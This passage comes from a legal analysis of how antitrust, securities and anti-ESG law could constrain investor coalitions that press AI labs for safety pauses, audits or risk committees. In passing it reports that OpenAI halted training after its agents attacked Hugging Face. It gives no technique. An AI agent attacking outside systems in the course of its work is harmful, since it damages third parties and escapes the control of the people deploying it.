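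To be justified, the pact would also have to work. The subscribers do not accuse Meta or any Chinese developer of joining it. If one of them builds the same model six months later, the other labs' pause will only have delayed the danger, which helps only if engineers use the time to find a defence. Amodei's plan assumes that engineers would do so and that China would eventually join. The state newspaper China Daily has already objected to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware.

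A plaintiff would then ask why the labs needed an agreement. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators and OpenAI stopped some of its training, each acting on its own. The labs could answer that OpenAI stopped only after its agents had attacked another company, and that any lab pausing before an accident loses ground to its rivals. This is a serious argument, but the labs are free to lobby for a law that binds them all.

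The argument is most likely to succeed for a delay much narrower than a general slowdown. Suppose testers find that a new model can shut down a common type of power-station control system, and the labs agree to hold back models with that ability for 90 days while the manufacturer repairs it. The danger is specific, the delay ends on a known date, and outsiders can check both. Security researchers already keep quiet about many software flaws until the maker has fixed them. A court could see the delay as part of a joint repair and apply the rule of reason, though the labs would still be rivals who had agreed on what not to release.

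Safety may also matter after a court has found a violation. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction normally considers the public interest, and could refuse to order the labs to end the slowdown. Customers could still collect damages for their losses, and investors who had helped arrange the pact might have to pay them.

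## Whether holding shares as an investment protects the coalition

Investors have one defence that the labs lack, the Section 7 safe harbour for shares bought solely for investment. Judge Kernodle did not let BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard use it to end the coal case early, but a coalition that asked AI labs for safety work would have a better claim to it. The safe harbour applies only to Section 7, so passive funds can still violate Section 1 if they make an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade.

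### What the agencies count as passive

The FTC and Justice Department give the fullest official account of the safe harbour in their *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025), filed in the Texas case. They read the word "solely" strictly, so an investor who wants a good return still loses the protection by having a second motive, such as changing how a whole industry behaves.

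The agencies then said that a passive investor may talk to directors about board size, pay policies and public reporting. It may not push for "specific operational or strategic decisions that reduce a company's competitive intensity", or threaten to sell its shares unless the company competes less. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2025) found it unclear when investors who lobby several competitors for good governance go beyond what the agencies allow.

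A request for a board committee on catastrophic risk is the safest, because it concerns how directors organise their oversight and leaves every decision about models to them. Asking a lab to hire an outside auditor and publish the results is also fairly safe, since it concerns public reporting. That request becomes riskier if the investors add that the lab must hold back any model that fails, because they are then asking for a decision about what to sell.

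A plaintiff can cite investors' joint action against them even when its subject is safe. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) notes that the managers' aligned votes on disclosure were among the allegations that persuaded Kernodle that they might have coordinated.

A training pause is clearly an operational and strategic decision, so investors who press for one should assume that the safe harbour no longer protects them. Losing that protection does not itself break the law. A plaintiff must still show that the use of the shares may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies accept that active investors have wide latitude to force changes at a single company.

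The investor's other holdings therefore matter. A fund that owns shares in Anthropic and no other AI developer could say that a pause protects its money from a ruinous accident, and it would gain nothing if customers moved to Google. A fund that also owned Alphabet would recover some of its loss on Anthropic. The agencies' concession about leaving one market for a more profitable one may not cover an investor that also owns a competitor that would benefit. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days. Any fund tracking that index would then own it alongside Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

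Outside shareholders in Anthropic could also argue that they have no influence to misuse, because the founders and the company's trust can outvote them. This is a good argument about votes, but Section 7 also covers other uses of shares. A holder that offered new capital in return for a pause would have influence beyond its votes.

A similar test applies before an investor buys. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a buyer of voting shares worth more than about $130 million must normally notify the agencies and wait. Stinson explains that a buyer with no intention of taking part in basic business decisions is exempt up to 10% of the company, or 15% if it is an institution. The investment fund ValueAct paid $11 million in 2016 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had misused this exemption. The fund had bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two oilfield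 rivals that planned to merge, and the department said it intended to influence both. A fund that joined a campaign for a training pause and then bought a large block of Anthropic shares would risk the same claim.

### When investors count as one owner

American securities law also separates passive investors from active ones, but it does so to warn the market that someone may be seeking control. An investor that acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake. The long form, Schedule 13D, is due within five business days and requires the investor to disclose its plans. Investors that do not seek to change or influence control can use a shorter form, Schedule 13G. Index managers file the short form for many companies, so losing the right to use it would be expensive.

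Investors who act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares count as a single owner, called a "group", and must report if their combined holding exceeds 5%. Ten funds with 0.6% each would hold 6% and have to report. A coalition crosses the threshold as soon as it forms if one member already holds more than 5%, as BlackRock does at Alphabet. Investors can lawfully form a group above 5% as long as they report it.

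When the SEC revised the reporting rules in 2023, it explained that shareholders do not form a group merely by exchanging views, jointly recommending a change in board structure, or filing a non-binding proposal together. They form one if they agree on how to vote. A joint letter asking Alphabet for a risk committee therefore does not make its signers a group, provided that nobody promises to vote a certain way.

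In February 2025 the SEC's staff issued new answers on how hard a single investor may press management and still use the short form. Investors had until then relied on an earlier staff answer about which topics they could raise without losing the short form, according to White & Case's *Under pressure* (2025). Under the new answers, published in the staff interpretations on the SEC's website (SEC 2017, last updated 17 November 2026), an investor may explain its views and how they could affect its votes. It may lose the short form if it "exerts pressure on management to implement specific measures", for example by hinting that it will oppose directors unless the company adopts a particular social or environmental policy.

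Investors cut back their meetings with companies for a time, then began sending agendas in advance and opening with disclaimers, according to Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs* (2026). On 2 September 2026 the staff added three answers. An investor can keep the short form if the company asked for the meeting, if the investor only asks the company to explain a filing, or if the investor tells someone running a campaign against management how it might vote. Freedman, Mantel and Astore (2026), in *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage*, expected large investors to welcome the change. None of these answers lets an investor on the short form pressure a company. A fund may ask Alphabet what a sentence about safety testing in its annual report means, but adding that its vote on the directors depends on the reply is risky.

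| Request to a lab | Within the safe harbour, on the agencies' account? | Compatible with Schedule 13G? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a board committee on catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, unless the investor ties it to votes on directors |
| Publish the results of an outside safety audit | Probably | Yes, with the same limit |
| Release no model that fails the audit | Probably not | Uncertain; stating a view is safer than pressing for it |
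| Pause training | No | Uncertain; stating a view is safer than pressing for it |

An investor can pass one test and fail the other because the antitrust agencies look mainly at what an investor asks for, while the SEC staff also look closely at how it asks. An investor that calmly told Anthropic's management that it favoured a pause might still qualify for the short-form Schedule 13G but lose the safe harbour. One that threatened to vote out directors who refused to form a committee could keep the safe harbour but lose the short form. The SEC staff have confirmed that failing the Hart-Scott-Rodino test does not by itself disqualify an investor from Schedule 13G.

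The SEC then published a report on 7 October 2026 about Climate Action 100+ and the 2021 vote at Exxon. The Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026) reports that the commission brought no case but had "serious concerns". In its view, when an organisation flags votes and puts pressure on members who vote differently, this may be evidence of an unspoken agreement, despite any disclaimers by the members. The commission wrote that the same analysis applies to any similar organisation, so it would cover a coalition on AI. The report is guidance and has not been tested in court.

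In December 2025, an executive order told the SEC to consider whether investors who coordinate through proxy advisers can form a group, according to The National Law Review's *Proxy Advisors in the Crosshairs*. If the SEC decided that they can, two funds that followed the same recommendation on an AI proposal would face more questions about whether they had acted as a group.

All these reporting rules apply only to classes of voting shares that a company has registered with the SEC. A company must register a class when it lists the shares on an exchange or, more rarely, when it has a very large number of shareholders. OpenAI is still private, so its investors can coordinate without filing either form, but they remain subject to antitrust law.

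Anthropic's investors came under the rules when it listed in November. Those who already held more than 5% of its voting shares can generally use the short form, which is due by mid-February 2027. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock and may not have to file. Early backers who already act as a group to influence control would have to switch to the long form if they recruited a member with more than 2%. Most funds are unlikely to reach the 5% threshold, since 5% of Anthropic's outstanding shares cost about $55 billion at the offer price.

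### Europe and Britain

European rules on acting together come from takeover law and carry a much heavier penalty. Investors who act in concert and together pass a threshold, often 30% of the votes, must offer to buy out all the other shareholders.

To reassure ordinary shareholders, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a list in 2013 of joint activities that do not in themselves amount to acting in concert. Investors may discuss what to raise with a board, make joint representations to it, put items on the agenda and call a meeting. They may also agree to vote the same way on a particular resolution, including one on environmental or social policy, which would make them a group in the United States. ESMA left the appointment of directors off the list, and national regulators decide those cases on their facts.

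Britain's Takeover Panel also does not normally treat shareholders as acting in concert merely because they vote together on a resolution. But it presumes they are when they call, or threaten to call, a meeting to replace directors and take control of the board.

Neither set of rules directly affects the frontier labs today. Google DeepMind is a British company, but Alphabet owns all of it, so nobody could make a takeover bid for it on the market. Mistral is French and unlisted. The European lists are more useful as a model for American guidance, because they name specific joint activities in advance. They cover only takeovers, so a coalition that stayed within them could still break competition law.

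### When securities law displaces antitrust

Investors might argue that the SEC's supervision rules out antitrust claims. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors had sued ten investment banks that formed syndicates, or groups, to sell new technology shares during the boom of the late 1990s. The investors alleged that the banks had agreed to sell popular shares only to buyers who promised to buy more later at rising prices, pay inflated commissions or take less attractive shares as well.

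The Court dismissed the case by seven votes to one. It held that securities law displaces antitrust law where the two are clearly incompatible. It considered that the SEC had the power to supervise the conduct and had used it, that the two bodies of law might give conflicting instructions, and that the conduct lay squarely within the area that securities law regulates. Members of a syndicate have to talk to each other and to buyers to price an issue, and only a fine line separates what the SEC allows from what it forbids. The Court feared that juries in different cities would draw that line in different places, and that banks would abandon lawful conduct to be safe.

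This reasoning applies poorly to a coalition that asks labs to slow down. The SEC supervises what shareholders must disclose when they act together, but it has no rules on how fast a company may develop a product. Investors can easily comply with both securities and antitrust law by filing the right form and not seeking a cartel. In the *Billing* litigation, the SEC told the trial court that antitrust suits would interfere with its work. In the Texas case, however, the Justice Department consulted the SEC before filing its brief against the asset managers, which suggests that the SEC saw no conflict there.

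A financing syndicate that negotiates its terms together has a better argument. Alphabet and Microsoft were among the buyers in the private placement alongside Anthropic's listing. In November the SEC's staff explained that investors in such a deal do not form a group merely by negotiating jointly through a lead investor or a shared lawyer, if each decides for itself whether to buy and signs for itself. The staff's answer was about reporting and did not mention antitrust, but it shows that the SEC considers joint negotiation normal. That would help investors who had agreed only on a price or on how long to keep the shares.

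Lower courts have disagreed about when securities regulation blocks antitrust claims. In 1990, before *Billing*, a federal appeals court in New York threw out a claim that Macy's and the Canadian developer Campeau had agreed to stop bidding against each other for a chain of department stores, because the SEC already regulated takeover bids. In 2008 a Boston judge refused to dismiss a suit accusing private equity firms of agreeing not to compete for each other's buyouts. The firms later settled for about $590 million.

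*Billing* probably would not protect a condition requiring a lab to stop training, even if investors wrote it into a share purchase, because the SEC does not supervise that subject. Lenders would have an even weaker claim to protection, because a federal appeals court held in 2023 that notes from a syndicated loan of about $1.8 billion were not securities, which would put most loans of this kind beyond the SEC's authority.

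Lenders who share a loan have the ordinary antitrust defence that they cannot pool their money without common terms. A requirement that the lab report any serious accident within a day helps them protect the loan. A ban on a class of model is much harder to connect to repayment, and anyone challenging it would ask whether the lenders also held shares in the lab's competitors.

### Investors who compete with the labs or supply them

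The largest holders probably can't use the safe harbour. In the du Pont case, the Supreme Court ruled that du Pont's stake in General Motors was not merely an investment, because du Pont had used it to win sales. Amazon, Google and Nvidia also sell to the companies they invest in. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure.

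The agencies' brief also cites a 1967 decision about Greyhound, the bus company, which wanted to buy 20% of a parcel carrier that it both competed and cooperated with. The Supreme Court found that the purchase raised serious questions under Section 7. Google also both competes and cooperates with Anthropic.

These investors also have unusual reasons to want or oppose a slowdown. If a pause cost Anthropic $1 billion in profit, Google would bear about $137 million of the loss through its 13.7% stake, but it would gain overall if more than about 14% of the lost profit moved to its own Gemini models. Nvidia would usually lose from a pause, because labs that train less need fewer chips. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and develops its own models.

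If three pension funds agree to ask Anthropic for a pause, a court would most likely apply the rule of reason, because none of the funds makes AI models. If Google joins them and Anthropic agrees, two competing labs have agreed that one of them will pause, and a court might condemn that agreement per se. The pension funds would then be participants in it.

A company that makes no competing product can also be liable. When Apple was preparing to sell e-books in 2010, it arranged for five large publishers to move together to a new pricing system, and prices rose. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that Apple had broken Section 1, and a majority of the judges applied the per se rule because Apple had organised a price-fixing agreement among the publishers. The toy retailer Toys "R" Us lost a similar case in 2000 after it persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouses.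 Nvidia sells chips to nearly every lab, so it would be in a similar position if it passed assurances between them.

Cloud companies also know things that other investors don't. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in return for rights to shares or revenue, some rights to be consulted, and commitments that the labs would spend much of the money on their clouds. The staff warned that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked, but did not find that anyone had broken the law.

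If such a company attends a coalition meeting, a plaintiff can ask what it told the others about a lab's next model. The simplest protection is to leave suppliers and competitors out. A coalition that includes them would have to limit its meetings to public information, and would still find it hard to prove later that it had done so.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act also bars the same person from being a director or senior officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small amounts of competing business. A plaintiff need not show any harm. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 after the two companies began competing in phones and the FTC started asking questions.

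Investors could break this rule with good intentions, for example by nominating the same safety expert to the boards of Alphabet and Anthropic. The agencies also apply it when a firm appoints two different people to represent it on rival boards. Section 8 does not mention board observers, who attend meetings without voting, but an observer from a competitor can still pass information between the companies. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership.

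### Public pension funds and state immunity

Public funds are among the most willing members of investor coalitions, and some may hope that antitrust law does not apply to them. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a Californian programme that kept raisins off the market to prop up their price, because the state itself had imposed the programme.

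Unlike the legislature, a state agency such as a pension fund normally has to show that the state clearly intended to displace competition before it can claim state-action immunity. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled against a local hospital authority in Georgia that had bought its only real rival, because the state had given it only a general power to buy hospitals. A law requiring a fund to invest prudently is just as general, and it does not authorise the fund to help slow AI development. The Court has also left open whether the immunity applies at all when a state acts as an ordinary buyer or investor.

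Other protections limit who can sue and for how much. Private plaintiffs generally cannot recover damages from a state in federal court, but courts disagree about which pension funds count as the state. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that Missouri's fund for teachers did not. Even funds that do count can be sued by the federal government or another state, and states are the plaintiffs to worry about after the Texas case. City and county funds have clearer protection because a 1984 statute bars antitrust damages against local governments, though a court can still order them to stop the conduct. Foreign state investors such as Singapore's GIC have little protection because sovereign immunity under American law does not cover commercial activity.

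Private members gain almost no antitrust protection by acting alongside a public fund. An asset manager or a church could share in a state's immunity only if the state had clearly authorised the conduct and its officials actively supervised it.

A legislature could give its own funds stronger protection by telling them exactly what to do. In 2015 California told its two largest pension funds to stop investing in thermal coal companies, so those funds sold because a statute required it, not because they had agreed with anyone. A similar statute on frontier labs would protect a fund that sold its shares or refused to buy new ones. It would give much less protection to a fund that used its shares to arrange a slowdown with investors from other states.

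## State anti-ESG laws, fiduciary suits and proxy voting rules

Antitrust cases take years, and officials who dislike an investor coalition have quicker ways to hurt its members. A state can move its pension money to another manager or make it costly to advise shareholders. Savers can also sue the people who run their retirement plan. Neither the state nor the savers have to prove harm to competition.

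### How the Texas boycott law works

In 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 13 (SB 13) against financial firms that "boycott" energy companies. The comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, lists these firms, and state pension funds must sell their holdings in them. He presumes that a firm is boycotting if it does not answer his questions within 60 days. To win a state contract worth more than $100,000, vendors with ten or more employees must promise not to boycott energy companies, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes Down Texas Anti-ESG Investment Law*.

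A boycott is defined broadly as any action meant to penalise a fossil fuel company or limit business with it, unless the firm taking the action had an "ordinary business purpose". A bank that stops lending to a driller because it expects the driller to go bankrupt should be safe, but one that cites the climate as its reason probably isn't. In practice, the comptroller decides which reason to believe.

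Texas published its first oil-boycott list in August 2022, with BlackRock on it. By June 2025 the comptroller had also identified about 332 investment funds (Texas Comptroller, 2025). The list binds six state bodies, including the teachers' and state employees' pension funds, which report each January on what they have sold. While BlackRock was listed, some of these bodies withdrew billions of dollars from the company. State-run accounts with more than $300 billion could not buy its shares or hire it, according to Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock Escapes Texas Oil-Boycott List After ESG Retreat* (2025).

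The Permanent School Fund alone withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock in 2024. If BlackRock charged 0.1% a year on that money, it lost $8.5 million in annual fees, which is very little for a firm that managed about $10 trillion. The same withdrawal would have taken more than 40% of the assets of a specialist manager with $20 billion. A state list may therefore be a greater risk for smaller coalition members than for the largest managers, unless the smaller members have no clients in that state.

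Neither SB 13 nor the firearms law that Texas passed alongside it singles out AI or technology companies, so an investor could press OpenAI or Alphabet on catastrophic risk without breaking either. But SB 13 also protects companies that use fossil fuel energy, and many data centres run on gas. Investors who refused to hold Alphabet because of its data centres' emissions would therefore be more likely to fall under the law than those who refused because of its safety testing. A legislature could also add AI to the list of protected industries. In 2023 Alabama and Utah passed boycott laws that cover timber, mining and farming as well as energy and firearms.

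### What the law cost public borrowers

Texas towns and school districts borrow by issuing bonds, which banks called underwriters buy and resell to investors. Many issuers auction their bonds, and they pay less interest when more banks bid. When the energy and firearms laws took effect in September 2021, five of the largest underwriters left the state's municipal bond market. They had handled about 35% of the debt, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here's What It Cost*.

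Garrett and Ivanov (2023) found in *Gas, Guns, and Governments* that issuers that had relied on those five banks held fewer auctions, negotiated with a single bank more often, and got worse prices. They estimated that Texas borrowers would pay between $303 million and $532 million in extra interest on about $32 billion borrowed in the first eight months, or 1 to 1.7 cents per dollar borrowed.

The study cannot separate the effects of the energy law from those of the firearms law, because both took effect at the same time. It also covers the period when the market had the least time to adjust. According to Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments*, the banks began to return in a limited way in May 2022, so the cost in later years may have been lower.

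The evidence from Oklahoma is more contested. A 2024 study for the Oklahoma Rural Association found that municipal borrowing costs there rose by an average of 59 basis points (0.59 percentage points), according to The Bond Buyer's *Borrowing costs rose in the wake of Oklahoma's anti-ESG law*. On a $10 million bond, that is $59,000 a year. Two months later, the American Energy Institute, which defends fossil fuels, disputed the result, as Carter (2024) reported in *Anti-ESG law not harming cities’ borrowing costs, study finds*. Both groups had an interest in the outcome, and the Texas study is better evidence.

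These costs may not deter a state from passing a similar law for AI, because towns and school districts pay the extra interest while state officials get the credit for standing up to Wall Street.

### The boycott law in court

The American Sustainable Business Council, a trade group, sued over SB 13 in 2024, and Judge Alan Albright struck the law down in February 2026. He held that the law's phrase "any action" covered speech that the First Amendment protects, such as arguing against fossil fuels or joining an environmental group. He also found the law too vague. Several listed firms had given ordinary business reasons for their decisions, and the comptroller had listed them anyway without explanation. The comptroller had also said firms could get off the list by leaving sustainable investing associations.

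Texas answered that it was only choosing where to put public money, and that declining to hire a firm is not punishment. In April Albright refused to suspend his ruling (Wilson, 2026, *Texas Climate Investing Blacklist Stays on Ice*). On 29 May the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, suspended the ruling in a one-sentence order, and the attorney general's office said it would resume enforcement (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Grants Stay of Injunction Blocking the Anti-ESG “Boycott Law”*). The vote was not along party lines, since two judges appointed by Democrats joined the order. The order did not decide whether the law is constitutional. At the hearing on 5 November, the panel told the state there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in the law (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Pushes Texas To Explain ESG Energy Boycott Law*).

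Even a final defeat for Texas would give investors limited protection. A state could no longer use a vague list to punish firms for what they say or whom they associate with, but its pension trustees could still prefer, one contract at a time, a manager who has made no promises about AI.

### How BlackRock got off the list

In June 2025, Glenn Hegar, then the Texas comptroller, removed BlackRock from the state's list of financial companies that boycott energy companies. He cited its stepping back from Climate Action 100+, its exit from the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative and its smaller number of funds that exclude oil and gas. At least in Texas, then, leaving the coalitions brought an asset manager a concrete benefit.

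BlackRock has since grown closer to Texas's leaders through the AI boom. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that in May 2026 its chief executive, Larry Fink, joined Governor Greg Abbott in Waco to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades. Texas needs electricians for its data centres, and BlackRock is investing in the centres and the gas plants that supply them. However, the company is still a defendant in the Texas coal suit.

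This is likely to affect a coalition's chances of winning BlackRock's vote on AI. If labs train fewer or smaller models, they need fewer data centres, so a manager that backed a slowdown would be working against investments its clients have made and Texas politicians have celebrated.

### Spence v. American Airlines

Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot, sued the company in 2023 over its 401(k) retirement plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires the people who run such plans to act prudently and to be loyal to savers by putting their financial interests ahead of everyone else's.

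The case was mainly about proxy voting. BlackRock managed some of the plans' funds and voted the shares in them, so shares held for savers who had never picked an ESG fund could be voted for climate proposals, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Texas Federal Court Allows an ERISA Fiduciary Challenge Against Alleged ESG Investing* explains.

In January 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty. He found that the airline's oversight of its retirement plans had been influenced by its own climate goals, including cleaner jet fuel, and by BlackRock's position as one of its largest shareholders. He also found that American had "utterly failed" to look properly into BlackRock's ESG activities. He found no breach of prudence, a result he called "shocking", because American had followed normal industry practice.

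In September 2025 O'Connor refused to award damages because Spence had not proved that the savers lost money, according to Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025). He did issue a permanent injunction. American may not allow voting or other stewardship that pursues non-financial ends for the plans, and it must add two independent members to the committee that runs them. It must also certify to savers every year that managers invest and vote only for financial returns, and publicly disclose any membership in groups such as the PRI or Ceres. In February 2026 the judge ordered it to pay about $4.6 million of the plaintiffs' legal fees, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc.*

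A plan can therefore lose in court even if its savers have no provable financial loss. But this is one trial judge's view, and other judges need not follow it. Martin, Amert and colleagues (2026) report in *Spence v. American Airlines* that by February 2026 no other court had ruled on the substance of how ERISA applies to ESG investing.

ERISA doesn't cover government pension funds or most church plans, which are the most eager members of investor coalitions. State law and their own trust documents govern them instead, and some states have tightened those rules. Since 2023, Florida has required managers of public money to consider only financial factors. Members of a traditional pension find it harder to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020) that retirees whose payments are fixed cannot sue over mismanagement that doesn't affect those payments. A New York City pension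 fund escaped a proposed class action in 2025 over its decision to sell nearly $4 billion of fossil fuel investments, according to Law360's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc., et al*.

When a company's retirement plan votes on AI issues, its greatest legal risk is a conflict of interest. Suppose a bank's plan votes for a proposal that labs hold back models able to break into computer systems. The proposal may be good for savers, but the bank also fears such attacks on itself. If emails show that the bank's security department suggested the vote, a judge who followed O'Connor could find that the plan's fiduciaries breached their duty of loyalty, even if the vote was wise.

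The plan would also have to explain how the demand would make it money. If an AI catastrophe would cost a $10 billion plan a fifth of its value, a campaign that made the catastrophe a tenth of a percentage point less likely would be worth $2 million to the plan, far more than the cost of writing letters. But O'Connor's injunction refers to "provable financial performance", and nobody can prove a return on preventing something that has never happened.

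That argument is also awkward in an antitrust case, because it shows that the investor gains when every lab slows down. The value of the lab itself is a safer justification for both purposes. OpenAI paused work on its next model after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a shareholder can point to an accident that delayed a product. Better testing at one lab may pay for itself whatever the other labs do.

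### Fewer ways to put a question to a vote

Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include qualifying shareholder proposals in its voting materials. In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it easier for a company to leave out proposals that concern ordinary business or matter little to its finances. The staff had previously given weight to an issue's importance to society, but since then they have looked at its importance to the particular company. That is easy to show for catastrophic risk at Anthropic but much harder at a retailer that only uses AI.

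In October 2025, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, signalled a possible break with the SEC's approach to shareholder proposals that only recommend an action, which include nearly all proposals on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). SEC staff had already stopped ruling on most disputes over excluding shareholder proposals, and they stopped entirely in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

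Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in 2026, 19% fewer than the year before. Social proposals fell from 209 to 141 and environmental ones from 110 to 75, while governance proposals rose by about a fifth, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). The firm suggests filers moved to subjects that companies could not easily exclude. Six filers sued over exclusions. Three cases settled, courts largely sided with the company in two, and one filer won.

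On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that Congress never gave it the power to make such a rule. Atkins had complained in July that one person was behind about 41% of the proposals that reached a vote and won a majority on only 8% of his, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. The complaint is fair, but one prolific filer is no reason to stop everyone else from filing. In a petition reported by ESG Dive, investors called the shareholder's voice "a foundational aspect of corporate ownership" and suggested ways to streamline the process instead.

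Without the federal shareholder proposal rule, state law and each company's charter or bylaws would decide whether it has to print a shareholder's proposal. If they didn't require this, a coalition would have to prepare and send its own voting materials to all the other shareholders (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*). The company could also vote the shares of anyone who returned its proxy card without ticking a box to withhold that permission. If holders of 40% of the votes returned the card and overlooked the box, management could cast all of those votes against a safety proposal. The SEC would also abolish the notices that investors file when they urge others how to vote without collecting their votes (SEC, 2026).

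Since September 2025, a listed Texas company can require anyone filing a shareholder proposal to hold at least $1 million of its shares or 3% of the votes, and to solicit holders of two thirds of the votes. SpaceX, which develops Grok, is incorporated in Texas, so a church with $200,000 of its shares could be unable to file a proposal there.

The 2027 proxy season will run under the same rules as 2026, and a court challenge is likely if the SEC goes ahead. A coalition that wants a vote on catastrophic risk therefore has at least one more season to try.

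### Pressure on proxy advisers

Small funds cannot study thousands of proposals a year, so they pay ISS or Glass Lewis for advice on how to vote. An AI safety proposal that either firm supports starts with votes its filers could not have won on their own.

The FTC opened an antitrust investigation of both firms in November 2025. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the SEC to review its rules for proxy advisers and to examine whether investment advisers breach their duties by following recommendations based on non-financial factors, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused on Proxy Advisors*. The Labor Department then issued a release that created new duties under ERISA, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). The proxy advisers had won a case in July 2025, when a federal appeals court ruled that the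 SEC's power over the solicitation of votes did not cover their advice.

In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to challenge the proxy adviser ISS. The department had understood in 1987 that ISS would advise on voting rights and governance and stay away from "corporate operations or business activities", according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). The department stressed that following a proxy adviser does not by itself raise competition concerns. But a recommendation to support a pause in AI training would be far outside what the letter described, while a recommendation on a board committee would still fit it.

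In November a Pennsylvania federal judge ordered ISS to tell the SEC who its clients are and how they cast each vote (Perera 2026, *SEC Can Get Proxy Adviser's Client Voting Data, Judge Says*). Mutual funds already publish their votes, but some other clients do not. A pension trustee may hesitate over a controversial AI proposal if federal officials could soon see the vote.

States have also tried to regulate proxy advice. Oklahoma's law requires a written financial analysis when an adviser recommends voting against management, but not when it agrees with management, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *ISS files suit to block Oklahoma’s anti-ESG proxy advisory law* (2026). Under such a law, the proxy adviser ISS would have to write this analysis to support an AI safety proposal that the board opposes, but not to reject it. A Kansas judge blocked a similar law for viewpoint discrimination,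 according to Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*.

| State law | What happened in court |
|---|---|
| Texas, energy boycotts | A trial judge struck it down in February 2026; the state may enforce it during the appeal |
| Oklahoma, energy boycotts | The state's supreme court struck it down in April 2026 as applied to the public employees' pension fund |
| Missouri, brokers' disclosure of ESG aims | A federal court permanently blocked it in August 2024 |
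| Texas, proxy advice | A federal judge put it on hold in August 2025 |
| Kansas and Indiana, proxy advice | Federal judges temporarily blocked both in June 2026 |
| Oklahoma, proxy advice | ISS sued in August 2026 to stop it taking effect on 1 November |

States have continued to sue under older laws despite these losses. In November 2026 Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, sued ISS, accusing it of steering investors towards ESG votes (Dickerson 2026, *Hanaway sues ISS, claims it's secretly pushing ESG agenda*).

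### Would AI safety draw the same opposition?

Republicans were largely united against climate coalitions, but they disagree about AI. The Trump administration opposes a slowdown and has dismissed the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. The president signed the order on proxy advisers on the same day as an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

Many Republicans in Congress and the states want more AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after 17 Republican governors had objected to the ban. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who signed the anti-ESG law SB 13, has also signed a law against AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri co-sponsored a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation before release. Tennessee's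 attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, sued BlackRock over its climate investing claims in 2023 and joined other attorneys general in 2025 to defend state AI laws.

Skrmetti's record shows that a coalition should take little comfort from this. An official can want strict rules for AI labs and still object when asset managers, rather than elected officials, write them. Much Republican support for AI laws also concerns children, fraud and states' rights, so it would probably carry over more easily to a request for safety audits than to a limit on training.

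The economic interests differ too. Coal states were defending the jobs, tax revenue and cheap electricity that came from an industry opposed to net zero, whereas leading AI labs have themselves asked for help to slow down. Conservative shareholder groups have also filed proposals on AI risk at Alphabet. But Texas wants data centres, gas producers want to supply them, and Nebraska's attorney general cited AI's demand for energy when he welcomed Vanguard's settlement. A coalition that asked for less computing power would therefore face many of the interests that fought the climate groups, along with politicians who fear losing to China.

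Officials have had little to subpoena because investors have not campaigned publicly on catastrophic risk. Non-profits, however, have already attracted attention. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Justice Department about foreign influence on American AI policy and named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its private litigation with Elon Musk, and the groups had to hire lawyers.

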